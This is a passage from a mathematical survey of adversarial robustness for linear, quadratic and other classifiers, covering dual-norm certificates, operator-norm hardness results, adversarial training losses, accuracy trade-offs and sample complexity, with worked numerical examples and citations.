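Σ_k p_k(f_k(x) − f_y(x)) + H(p) + ε‖Σ_k p_k(w_k − w_y)‖_q,

where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k is the entropy of p. With ten classes this search has nine dimensions, however many pixels the image has. It is still not a standard convex problem, because the last term is convex and we are maximising.

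An upper bound is much easier to compute. The norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, so replacing the last term by εΣ_k p_k‖w_k − w_y‖_q can only raise the maximum. The new problem has a closed-form solution, which amounts to putting every worst-case margin into the loss at once:

log(1 + Σ exp(−margin against j + ε‖w_j − w_y‖_q)).

In the example, the worst margins are 0.3 and 0.4, and the bound is 0.880, above the true maximum of 0.828. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) proves the same kind of bound for neural networks, using a certified lower bound on each margin instead of its exact value.

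### Inputs that must stay within limits

Pixel brightness cannot go below 0 or above 1, so an attacker can't always use the perturbation that the dual-norm formula assumes. A certificate that ignores the limits is still sound, since limits only remove perturbations, but it may be loose.

Let c_i be how far the input entry x_i can move in the harmful direction. If the attacker wants to lower the score, c_i is x_i when w_i is positive, because the entry must decrease, and 1 − x_i when w_i is negative. The exact answer depends on the norm.

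**When p = ∞**, the budget applies to each entry separately, so the attacker moves each one by ε or c_i, whichever is smaller. The score falls by Σ|w_i| min(ε, c_i). In the example, with x = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, both entries have enough room and the score can fall by the full 0.7. It can rise by only 0.4, because x1 is already at its maximum of 1 and only x2 can move.

**p = 1.** The attacker uses the budget on the entry with the largest absolute weight until that entry reaches the limit of its range, then on the next largest, and so on. This is optimal because moving any of the budget from a larger weight to a smaller one would make the score fall less. At ε = 0.6, the attacker raises x2 by 0.5, which brings it to 1, and lowers x1 by the remaining 0.1. The score falls by 2 + 0.3 = 2.3 instead of the 2.4 that the unrestricted formula gives.

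For **p = 2**, each entry moves by λ|w_i| or to its limit, whichever is the smaller change, with the same λ for all entries. The 2-norm of the perturbation grows with λ, so a one-dimensional search finds the λ at which the norm equals ε. If the norm is less than ε even with every entry at its limit, the attacker moves every entry to its limit.

At ε = 0.8 under the 2-norm, the unrestricted perturbation is (−0.48, 0.64), which would lower the score by 4 but take x2 past 1. Clipping x2 back to 1 lowers the score by 3.44 but leaves the perturbation's norm below 0.8. The best permitted perturbation is about (−0.62, 0.5), which lowers the score by about 3.87. Clipping the unrestricted perturbation gives the best permitted one under the ∞-norm, but not under the 2-norm. Under the 1-norm at ε = 0.6, clipping would lower the score by 2, while the best permitted perturbation would lower it by 2.3.

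Hein and Andriushchenko treat the reverse problem of finding the smallest perturbation within the limits that brings a margin to zero. For p = 1, 2 and ∞ their algorithms take time proportional to d log d for d entries, most of it for sorting. For p = 2, for instance, entry i reaches its limit at λ = c_i/|w_i|. Sorting these values divides the search into ranges, and within each range the fall in the margin is a linear function of λ, so the last step is one division. (Their printed pseudocode for p = ∞ swaps the two directions of movement at the end, but the accompanying proof has them right.)

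The limits leave the example classifier's three radii of 1/7, 0.2 and 0.25 unchanged, because the perturbations that reach the boundary stay between 0 and 1. They matter more for inputs at the extremes, such as an image of pure black and pure white pixels, where each pixel can move in only one direction. If the limits block the harmful direction for pixels that carry half of the total absolute weight, the worst change in the score under an ∞-norm bound is half its unrestricted value. Sometimes no attack exists. For example, the score 3x1 − 4x2 + 5 is at least 1 for every permitted input, so the radius is infinite.

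The 1-norm rule of changing the best entries first breaks down if the attacker must change a feature completely or not at all. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) considers an adversary who deletes features by setting them to zero. Each feature has a cost, and the total cost must stay within a budget. Suppose deleting one feature lowers the score by 6 at a cost of 3, and deleting another lowers it by 5 at a cost of 2. With a budget of 3, the adversary can delete only one of them, and the worst fall is 6, from deleting the first, even though deleting the second lowers the score more per unit of cost.

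Dekel and colleagues relax the problem by allowing partial deletions. The adversary then deletes the second feature and a third of the first, for a fall of 7, a sound but loose bound. They prove that the relaxation always has a best solution with at most one partly deleted feature, and that the relaxation is exact if every cost is 0 or 1 and the budget is a whole number.

### How far all the scores can move together

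Sometimes the change in the whole list of scores matters, and not only whether one overtakes another. The scores might be the input to a further calculation, for example. Let W be the matrix with one row of weights for each class, so that a perturbation δ changes the scores by Wδ. If we measure δ in the p-norm and the change in the scores in the r-norm, the worst change is ε‖W‖_{p→r}, where the operator norm

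‖W‖_{p→r} = the largest r-norm of Wδ over all δ with p-norm at most 1

plays the part that the dual norm plays for a single score.

Guth, Maldague and Urschel (2023), in *Estimating the matrix p → q norm*, list three cases in which an efficient algorithm can compute it for every matrix:

- If r = ∞, only the score that moves most counts, so the answer is the largest q-norm of any row, with q the conjugate of p.
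- If p = 1, the best attack spends the whole budget on one input entry, so the answer is the largest r-norm of any column.
- If p = r = 2, the answer is the largest singular value of W, which standard linear algebra software computes.

The first two cases are the same problem with W transposed. The table gives the values for the three-class example, where the rows of W are (2, −1), (−1, 3) and (2, −2).

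| Norm of δ → norm of the change in scores | How to find it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ → ∞ | Largest row 1-norm | 4 |
| 2 → ∞ | Largest row 2-norm | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| 1 → 1 | Largest column 1-norm | 6 |
| 2 → 2 | Largest singular value | about 4.57 |
| ∞ → 1 | Try every corner | 11 |

These numbers give weaker guarantees than the pairwise formula. At ε = 0.1, the ∞ → ∞ norm shows that no score moves by more than 0.4, so a margin could fall by up to 0.8. That bound is too loose to rule out an error, although the pairwise formula proves that the prediction is safe.

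The ∞ → 1 norm was easy to find only because the example has two inputs. Every output counts toward this norm, and the perturbation that is best for one output may be bad for another. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2009) gives a short proof that the general problem is hard. The proof uses maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

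They build a matrix with one column for each point and one row for each edge. Each row has 1 and −1 in the columns for the edge's two ends and 0 elsewhere. For a triangle, the rows are (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). The worst δ under the ∞-norm is at a corner, so each of its entries is 1 or −1, which assigns each point to one of two groups. An edge between the groups then gives an output of 2 or −2, and an edge within a group gives 0. The ∞ → 1 norm is therefore twice the maximum cut.

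In the triangle, two of the three points must share a group, so at most two edges run between the groups. The norm is therefore 4, less than the 6 it would be if all three outputs could reach 2 at once. An efficient method for computing this norm would solve maximum cut on every graph. The same construction works for ∞ → r with any finite r, and Hendrickx and Olshevsky show that even approximating these norms to within some fixed relative error is NP-hard.

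The p → r norm is also hard to compute for many finite values of p. Guth and colleagues credit Steinberg with proving that it is NP-hard whenever p > r. Hendrickx and Olshevsky prove the same for p → p norms with any rational p other than 1 and 2. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) study the case p < r in *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms*. They show that, under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within any constant factor if p and r are finite, above 1 and on the same side of 2.

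Some cases are easier. If r ≤ 2 ≤ p, which includes ∞ → 1, an efficient algorithm can get within a factor of π/2 ≈ 1.57 of the exact value. If W has no negative entries and p ≥ r, the norm can be computed exactly, because the attacker doesn't have to resolve conflicting signs. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) gives a fast approximation for such matrices. The ∞ → 1 problem is also manageable when there are few classes. Transposing W turns it into a search over one sign for each class, so ten classes need only 512 trials even if the image has thousands of pixels.

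For the 2 → r norm with r ≥ 2, Guth and colleagues try each row of the matrix and the main singular vector as perturbations and keep the best. This is an attack, so it gives a lower bound on the norm. They also prove that the true norm is at most a known factor times this estimate, which gives an upper bound. For a matrix with a million rows and columns, the factor is at most 3.985 for the 2 → 4 norm and at most 11.081 for an extension to other pairs of norms.

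### Combined budgets

An attacker may be able to choose between two kinds of perturbation, such as small changes to every pixel or larger changes to a few. The permitted set is then the union of two norm balls, and the worst-case change to a single linear margin is the larger of the worst cases for each ball. With an ∞-norm budget of 0.1 or a 1-norm budget of 0.15, the example score can fall by up to 0.7 or 0.6 respectively, so the worst case is 0.7.

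Mixing the two does not help the attacker. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for an attacker who uses a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. Half of each gives a fall of 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. Using both budgets in full would give a fall of 1.3, but it would also allow a larger set of perturbations. The result also depends on using norm balls. In Tramèr and Boneh's model, an attacker who mixes ∞-norm noise with small rotations and translations is stronger than one who can pick either type but not combine them, even against a linear classifier.

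Safety against two norms can imply safety against a third. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) observes that if a linear classifier is safe on a 1-norm ball and an ∞-norm ball, it is safe on their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of their points. Since ‖w‖_2² ≤ ‖w‖_1‖w‖_∞, the 2-norm radius is at least the square root of the product of the other two radii. In the example, this bound is √(0.25/7) ≈ 0.189, close to the true radius of 0.2. For an image with 3,072 entries, a 1-norm radius of 8 and an ∞-norm radius of 8/255, the bound is 0.50, whereas the largest 2-norm ball inside the union of the two balls has a radius of only about 0.15.

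If a perturbation must satisfy both an ∞-norm and a 1-norm budget, the methods for limited inputs still apply, with the ∞-norm limit ε further restricting how far each entry can move. With an ∞-norm limit of 0.1 and a 1-norm limit of 0.15, the attacker raises x2 by 0.1 and lowers x1 by 0.05. The score falls by 0.55, which is less than either budget alone would allow.

To certify this, we split the weights (3, −4) into (3, −3) + (0, −1) and apply one budget to each part. The 1-norm limit bounds the effect of the first part by 0.15 × 3, and the ∞-norm limit bounds the effect of the second by 0.1 × 1. The total is 0.55, which the attack achieves, so the attack is optimal.

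Even when there is a formula for the worst case under a union of budgets, there may be no good classifier for that union. Tramèr and Boneh use a problem like Zhao's, with many weak features of mean η or −η and one strong feature that usually equals the label, 1 or −1. A 1-norm budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, and an ∞-norm budget of 2η can reverse the means of all the weak ones. They prove that every classifier, linear or not, has an average error rate of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

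## Linear models trained against the worst case

Training usually chooses a classifier's weights by minimising the average loss over a set of labelled examples. Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss instead, so in principle it has to find the most harmful perturbation of every example each time the weights change. For a two-class linear classifier, the dual norm makes this search unnecessary.

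### The worst-case loss as a formula

Let the label y be 1 or −1, so that the margin is y(w·x + b). The usual classification losses fall as the margin rises, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, therefore replace the inner search by evaluating the loss at the worst-case margin, y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_q. For the two most common losses, this gives

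robust hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_q),

robust logistic loss = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_q)).

For the example classifier at x = (1, 0.5) with label 1, the worst perturbation of ∞-norm at most 0.1 lowers the margin from 1 to 0.3. The hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.7, and the logistic loss from 0.313 to 0.554.

Both robust losses are convex in the weights and bias. The worst-case margin is a linear function of these parameters minus a norm, so it is concave. Each loss is a decreasing convex function of that margin, and such a function of a concave function is convex. Any local minimum of the training problem is therefore global.

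Goodfellow and colleagues give the logistic formula for the ∞-norm as log(1 + exp(y(ε‖w‖_1 − w·x − b))), which is correct only for y = 1. For y = −1 the norm term has the wrong sign, so the perturbation lowers the loss instead of raising it. If the example input had label −1, its ordinary loss would be 1.313 and its true worst-case loss 1.868, but their formula gives 0.854. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* gives the correct formula.

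Regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, works slightly differently, because the squared error grows in both directions. The attacker pushes the prediction away from the target on whichever side it already lies. With weights β and no bias, the worst squared error is

(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖_q)²,

as Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, state for every p-norm. If the weights (3, −4) predict 1 and the target is 1.5, the squared error is 0.25, but the worst case at ε = 0.1 is (0.5 + 0.7)² = 1.44.

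### A norm inside the loss and a norm outside it

To prevent overfitting, practitioners have long added a penalty on the size of the weights, such as c‖w‖_1, to the training loss. This is called regularisation or weight decay. The robust losses also contain a norm, but it is inside the loss, where its effect depends on the margin.

With the logistic loss and ε‖w‖_1 = 0.7, the attack raises the loss by 0.24 for an example with a margin of 1, by 0.00005 for a margin of 10, and by almost exactly 0.7 for a margin of −10. A penalty of 0.7 outside the loss adds 0.7 in all three cases. With the hinge loss, the norm inside the loss has no effect on an example whose worst-case margin is above 1.

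Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, prove bounds on how much the attack raises the average logistic loss. The increase is at most the outside penalty, ε‖w‖_q, because the slope of the loss never exceeds 1. It is at least half the classifier's error rate times ε‖w‖_q, because the slope is at least 1/2 on every misclassified example. For a classifier with a 10% error rate, the increase is thus between 5% and 100% of the outside penalty.

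The two kinds of norm term also lead to different weights when some classifier keeps every worst-case margin positive. Scaling up that classifier's weights and bias scales up every worst-case margin by the same factor, which drives the robust logistic loss towards zero. Robust training therefore doesn't limit the size of the weights in this case, whereas a penalty added outside the loss always does.

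Goodfellow and colleagues describe weight decay, which is added outside the loss, as more pessimistic than adversarial training because it keeps penalizing the weights even when the model classifies examples with a good margin. When they trained neural networks on handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was already too large and left the training error above 5%.

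### When robust training is ordinary regularisation

The outside penalty is the exact answer to a different worst-case problem. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, give the attacker one budget c for the whole training set, so that the norms of all the perturbations must add up to at most c. They assume that the data are not separable, meaning that every linear classifier gets at least one training example wrong. Then, for every w and b,

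worst total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + c‖w‖_q.

The right-hand side is the objective of an SVM with a norm penalty. (The standard SVM penalises the squared norm, which gives the same solutions for a suitably changed coefficient.)

The proof first shows that the total hinge loss rises by at most c‖w‖_q. A perturbation δ_i lowers the margin of example i by at most ‖δ_i‖_p‖w‖_q and raises its hinge loss by no more than that, and the perturbations share the budget c. The proof then shows that an attacker can achieve this rise. Because the data are not separable, some example is on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss grows one for one as the margin falls. Using all of c to lower that example's margin raises the total by exactly c‖w‖_q.

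Three training points illustrate the effect of each assumption. Let (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5) be positive and (0, 0.5) negative. No line separates the two classes, because the negative point is midway between the positive ones. The example classifier gives the points margins of 1, −5 and 2, so their hinge losses are 0, 6 and 0. A shared ∞-norm budget of 0.1 raises the total loss from 6 to 6.7, as the theorem predicts. If each point has its own budget of 0.1, the total rises to 7.4 instead. The negative point still contributes nothing, because its worst-case margin is 1.3.

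Removing (−1, 0.5) makes the data separable, and doubling the weights to (6, −8) gives margins of 2 and 4. A shared budget of 0.1 can lower the smaller margin to 0.6, so the worst total hinge loss is 0.4, but the penalised formula gives 1.4. Xu and colleagues note that on separable data the formula is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The theorem makes precise the common remark that regularised classifiers are more robust, but its guarantee is weak for any single input. With 10,000 training points and c = 10, the average perturbation is only 0.001 per point. Xu and colleagues regard the usual alternative, a separate budget for each point, as overly conservative for noise because it allows the worst-case perturbation of every example at once. That is a good reason to prefer the shared budget for random measurement errors, but it does not apply to an attacker who can alter every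 input the classifier receives.

They also use the theorem to explain why regularised SVMs work on new data, by treating each test example as a perturbed copy of a training example with the same label. As the sample grows, the share of test examples with a same-label training example within any fixed distance approaches 1, so the penalised training loss bounds the test loss. However, the argument divides the input space into small cells whose number grows exponentially with the dimension, so it proves that the SVM works given enough data but not that a realistic amount is enough.

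On this view, the penalty should match the shape of the noise. A 2-norm penalty corresponds to errors of the same size in every direction. If error sizes differ between features, the norm should be rescaled to match an ellipsoid. Norm balls and ellipsoids are poorly suited to features that are always positive, such as prices, because they include negative values when they are large enough. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, instead measure the change in each value by t − ln t − 1, where t is the new value divided by the old. This measure is zero when the value doesn't change and grows without limit as t approaches zero, so no finite budget allows a value to reach zero. Their training problem stays tractable, and they test it on SVMs.

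### Budgets on a whole distribution

A related attacker changes the distribution of the data instead of particular examples. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which one must move probability to turn the first into the second. Suppose the attacker may choose any distribution within distance ε of the training data, measured in the p-norm, without changing labels. If inputs have no limits, the worst average loss for both the hinge and the logistic loss is exactly

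ordinary average loss + ε‖w‖_q.

The upper bound holds because neither loss has a slope steeper than 1, so moving probability by an average distance of ε raises the average loss by at most ε‖w‖_q. The attacker can approach the bound by moving a tiny fraction of the probability very far in the most harmful direction.

This works even on separable data. In the two-point example with weights (6, −8), a shared budget of 0.1 averages 0.05 per point, and the formula gives a worst average loss of 0.05 × 14 = 0.7. If an attacker moves 1% of the probability from the point with margin 2 by a distance of 5, the margin of that portion falls to −68, its hinge loss becomes 69, and the average loss rises to 0.69. The attacker in the theorem of Xu and colleagues must move whole points, so it can raise the average loss to only 0.2.

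The outside penalty therefore protects against rare, very large changes as well as small, common ones. If the inputs are pixels between 0 and 1, changes that large are impossible, so the formula is only an upper bound. Giving every input its own budget of ε corresponds to a stricter distance, which limits how far any probability mass can move. For general losses and other Wasserstein distances, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi cite approximations that hold for small ε.

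### Sparse weights and sudden transitions in regression

The norm inside the squared error affects the solution in an unusual way. Expanding the square gives

(y − x·β)² + 2ε|y − x·β| × ‖β‖_q + ε²‖β‖_q².

The last term resembles an ordinary penalty. The middle term has a sharp corner where the prediction error is zero, which favors fitting the training data exactly.

With a single training point x = 1, y = 1, the worst error is |1 − β| + ε|β|. The best weight is β = 1 for every ε below 1, which fits the point exactly, and β = 0 for every ε above 1. Ridge regression minimises (1 − β)² + λβ². Its solution, β = 1/(1 + λ), shrinks gradually as λ grows and fits the point exactly only when λ = 0.

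Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general version for problems with at least as many weights as training points and linearly independent training inputs. When the budget is below some positive threshold, adversarial training yields a perfect fit whose weights have the smallest 1-norm for ∞-norm attacks, or the smallest 2-norm for 2-norm attacks. Increasing the budget within this range doesn't change the solution.

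They also compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. Under ∞-norm attacks, adversarial training set many weights to exactly zero, as does the lasso, which adds a 1-norm penalty to the squared error. Under 2-norm attacks, the weights resembled those of ridge regression at small budgets, but all dropped to zero at a budget of about 0.3.

### The price in accuracy

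Robust weights can make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. The cost has a closed form if the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with mean μ for y = 1 and −μ for y = −1, and each feature has independent noise of standard deviation σ. For a classifier without a bias, the worst-case margin is then also normally distributed, with mean w·μ − ε‖w‖_q and standard deviation σ‖w‖_2. The classifier fails when this margin is negative, so

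robust error = Φ((ε‖w‖_q − w·μ) / (σ‖w‖_2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove this for correlated noise as well. Setting ε to 0 gives the ordinary error.

Suppose one strong feature has mean 2, 1,000 weak features each have mean 0.1, and σ = 1. Without an attack, the most accurate classifier uses the vector of means, μ, as its weights. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) show in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that the best linear classifier under an ∞-norm attack gets its weights by moving each entry of μ towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. This halves the weak weights at ε = 0.05 and removes them at ε = 0.1.

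| Weights | Error at ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong 2, weak 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 15.5% | 95.6% |
| Strong 1.95, weak 0.05 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 7.0% | 72.4% |
| Strong feature only | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

Ignoring the weak features raises the ordinary error from 0.01% to 2.3%, but at a budget of 0.2 it lowers the robust error from 95.6% to 3.6%.

Under the 2-norm, Dobriban and colleagues find no such conflict if the classes are equally common. An attacker's best move is to push each input straight towards the other class, which has the same effect as moving each mean ε towards the other. The direction μ and the boundary halfway between the means both stay optimal.

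When the classes are unequal in size, the best robust classifier needs a different boundary from the best ordinary one. Let μ have length 1, let 20% of inputs be positive, and let the budget be 0.5. The best ordinary classifier predicts "positive" if x·μ exceeds 0.69, and the best robust one if it exceeds 1.39. Moving the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39 raises the ordinary error from 11.2% to 13.7% and lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6%. Under attack, the best ordinary classifier is therefore worse than one that always predicts "negative", which has an error of 20%.

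Using a nonlinear model does not remove this conflict. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier on this data, including a deep network, some linear classifier does at least as well on both ordinary and robust error. The proof relies on the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when its boundary expands by ε.

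When three classes lie along a line, a small change in class frequencies can make the best robust classifier stop predicting the middle class. If the middle class's region is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push every input out of it, so the region adds no robust accuracy and only shrinks the regions of the neighbouring classes.

Suggala and colleagues argue that the trade-off arises because the usual definition of robust error also counts attacks that change the correct answer. If robust error counts only attacks that preserve the answer of the most accurate possible classifier, that classifier minimises both ordinary and robust error, so there is no trade-off. The trade-off also disappears under the usual definition if the classes are far enough apart. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 points from two squares separated by a gap of 2, with 30% of the labels flipped. Ordinary error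 stayed at the unavoidable 30% for ∞-norm budgets up to 1 and could rise only at larger budgets.

This removes the conflict between the two goals, but ordinary training can still miss the robust solution. Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier by taking the correct weights and adding tiny weights on many irrelevant features. Its ordinary error is within 2 percentage points of the best possible, yet small attacks that leave the correct answer unchanged succeed on at least 95% of inputs.

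### How much data robust training needs

A classifier can be robust on its training examples and fragile on new ones. Rademacher complexity is one measure of this risk. To compute it, we assign a random sign to each of n training examples, measure how closely the scores of the best classifier in the hypothesis class can match the signs, and average over many assignments. A class that can match random signs well can also fit noise. For losses between 0 and B, the gap between the average loss on new data and on training data is, with high probability, at most 2B times the complexity of the losses plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

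*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) proves that ∞-norm attacks never lower the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers. If the class limits a norm of the weights other than the 1-norm, the complexity under attack must also grow with a power of the dimension d.

This is because the worst-case margin contains the dual-norm term −ε‖w‖_q, which is the same for all examples. In the complexity, this term is multiplied by the sum of the random signs, which typically has magnitude about √n. Averaged over the examples, the term adds at most about 0.4εL/√n to the complexity, where L is the largest q-norm of any weights in the class.

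For ∞-norm attacks, q = 1. If the class requires ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, then L = 1 in any dimension. If it requires ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1, the weights can all equal 1/√d, so L = √d, or about 55 for an image with 3,072 entries. For any p-norm attack, if the class limits the r-norm of the weights, L does not depend on the dimension when r ≤ q, and grows like d^(1/q − 1/r) when r > q. Limiting the 2-norm of the weights therefore keeps L independent of the dimension for 2-norm attacks, but not for ∞-norm attacks.

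How much the attack term matters depends on how the 2-norm of the inputs changes with the number of features, d. For weights with a limited 2-norm, the ordinary complexity is proportional to the typical 2-norm of the inputs. If that norm stays fixed as features are added, the attack term eventually dominates. For images, the norm grows like √d, so the ordinary complexity and the attack term grow together. In experiments, Yin and colleagues found that the gap between training and test performance under attack grew with the dimension, and that a 1-norm penalty could reduce it.

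Results differ under other measures. Yin and colleagues cite a proof that attacks do not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers, the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. They also cite a task with two normal distributions in d dimensions where ordinary accuracy requires only a constant number of examples, but robust accuracy requires a number proportional to √d.

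Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, find the best possible rate at which robust error approaches its minimum for normally distributed classes under any p-norm attack. The excess over the minimum is proportional to d/n times roughly e^(−r²/8), where r is a signal-to-noise ratio that takes the attack into account. An attack that lowers r from 6 to 4 therefore multiplies the excess error by about 12, so offsetting it takes about 12 times as many examples.

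### Finding the robust weights

A general-purpose convex solver can minimise the robust losses, but it is slow on large problems. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) solve the regression problem as a series of ridge regressions. This works because (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) over all η between 0 and 1. If a is the size of the prediction error and b is ε‖β‖_2, fixing one η for each example leaves a weighted ridge regression, which has a direct solution. The algorithm can then update each η and repeat. For classification, they use projected gradient descent, which takes a step downhill and then moves back to the nearest permitted point. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the regression method to kernel models, which apply a linear score to transformed inputs.

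Plain gradient descent also finds robust weights, but sometimes very slowly. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* studies it for logistic regression under ∞-norm attacks, on data that some linear classifier separates even after the attack. For any constant step size, the direction of the weights approaches the one with the largest worst-case margin among weights of 2-norm 1.

One of the paper's examples has two positive training points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.25, and the classifier has no bias term. Ordinary training leads to the direction (2, 1), which has the largest ordinary margin. Adversarial training leads to (1, 0), because the attacker can reduce the first point's second feature to zero. The distance to this limit shrinks only like ln(ln t)/ln t after t steps, and that ratio is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

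Under the 2-norm, adversarial training would not change the direction of the weights. When the weights have 2-norm 1, the attack lowers every margin by ε, so the direction with the largest ordinary margin also has the largest worst-case margin. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi accordingly find that 2-norm adversarial training has no effect on ordinary accuracy when the training data are robustly separable, while 1-norm and ∞-norm training reduce it. When the data are not robustly separable, 2-norm training improves ordinary accuracy in their model, and ∞-norm training improves it for small perturbation budgets but reduces it once the budget is large enough.

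Large steps also help less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. With a step size proportional to the planned number of steps T, ordinary logistic regression on separable data can reach a loss of about 1/T². *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves that no constant step size gives a comparable guarantee under attack. For any budget below 2 and any large enough T, it constructs a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on the budget.

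The dataset is a single point with one feature equal to 2 and an enormous number of tiny features, all smaller than the budget. The best robust weight on each tiny feature is zero, but the slope of the 1-norm changes sign there, so every step overshoots and the weights keep jumping across zero. Each jump adds little to ‖w‖_1, but there are so many tiny features that together they outweigh the progress on the large one. As a result, the loss increases infinitely often. On any one dataset it still falls roughly like 1/t in the long run, but the time before this rate appears depends on the data.

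## Quadratic, kernel, tree and nearest-neighbour classifiers

A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so the same perturbation is worst at every input. When the slope varies, its value at one input can be a very poor guide to the worst case. Take the quadratic score

s(x) = 1 − 2x1x2, evaluated at x = (0, 0), where the score is 1.

Its gradient, (−2x2, −2x1), is zero at the origin, so a linear approximation there predicts no change at any budget ε. But if an attacker moves both entries by ε in the same direction, the score falls to 1 − 2ε², which is the worst case under the ∞-norm and equals −1 at ε = 1. Under the 2-norm, each entry can move by only ε/√2 if both move equally, so the worst score is 1 − ε², or 0 at ε = 1.

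Several familiar non-linear classifiers have fast, exact methods for computing such scores without a search, though often only for certain norms.

### Quadratic scores under the 2-norm

Around any input x, a quadratic score has the form

f(x + δ) = f(x) + g·δ + δᵀAδ,

where g is the gradient at x and the symmetric matrix A describes the curvature. Minimising this over all δ with 2-norm at most ε is the trust-region problem. The name comes from optimisation algorithms that trust a quadratic approximation only within a certain distance. If A has a negative eigenvalue, the score curves downwards in some direction, and a downhill search may stop at the wrong point.

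The minimum can still be found exactly. Let −μ be the smallest eigenvalue of A, with μ > 0. We add μ(‖δ‖₂² − ε²) to the score. This term is negative inside the ball and zero on its surface, so the new function is a lower bound that equals the score on the surface. It is also convex, because the added term cancels the downward curvature. The new function is linear along the eigenvector for −μ, so we can move along it from any minimum to the surface without raising the value. The two functions therefore have the same minimum over the ball. *A survey of hidden convex optimization* (2019) lists this reformulation. In the example, μ = 1 and the new function is (δ1 − δ2)² + 1 − ε², whose minimum is 1 − ε².

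The S-lemma, a classical result about pairs of quadratic functions, gives the matching certificate. For ε > 0, the score is at least t throughout the ball if and only if some number λ ≥ 0 satisfies

f(x + δ) − t ≥ λ(ε² − ‖δ‖₂²) for every δ, inside the ball or outside it.

If such a λ exists, the score is at least t throughout the ball, because the right side is at least zero there. Surprisingly, a suitable λ also exists whenever the bound t is true. The condition is equivalent to one matrix having no negative eigenvalues, so finding the best t is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem with this kind of constraint. In the example, setting λ = 1 and t = 1 − ε² reduces the condition to (δ1 − δ2)² ≥ 0.

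The exact solution relies on a hidden convexity. *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) credits Fradkov and Yakubovich with using the fact that two quadratics without linear terms, evaluated at every δ, produce a convex set of value pairs, even if neither function is convex. The set of value triples from three general quadratics is usually not convex, so further constraints, such as pixel limits, can make the solution inexact. However, *A survey of hidden convex optimization* gives an exact version for linear limits that do not meet inside the ball.

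### Quadratic scores under the ∞-norm

An ∞-norm ball imposes a separate constraint δ_i² ≤ ε² on every entry, so the S-lemma no longer settles the matter. The problem now contains maximum cut, the NP-hard graph problem that also makes some operator norms hard to compute. Given a graph, let each input entry stand for one point, and take the score

f(x) = c − Σ(x_i − x_j)², summed over the edges, at x = 0.

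As in the proof for operator norms, the worst perturbation at ε = 1 splits the points into two groups, with entries of 1 for one group and −1 for the other. Each edge between the groups lowers the score by 4, so the worst score is c minus four times the maximum cut. For a triangle with c = 9, the maximum cut is 2 and the worst score is 1.

Semidefinite programming gives a bound by replacing each entry with a vector of length 1, and each (x_i − x_j)² with the squared distance between two vectors. This allows more freedom than a choice between 1 and −1. In the triangle, three vectors at 120 degrees to one another have pairwise squared distances of 3, for a total of 9 instead of 8. The resulting bound shows only that the score is at least 0, which is narrowly too weak to certify the prediction as safe.

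The triangle score is hard to minimise because it is concave. If the input belonged to the negative class, the attacker would maximise the score instead, which is easy because that problem is convex. The same quadratic classifier can therefore be easy to verify for one class and hard for the other.

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, measure how much an efficient method must increase the perturbation budget. For a quadratic score with n inputs, their algorithm either finds an adversarial example within a budget of order ε√(log n) or proves that none exists within ε. Linear classifiers require no increase.

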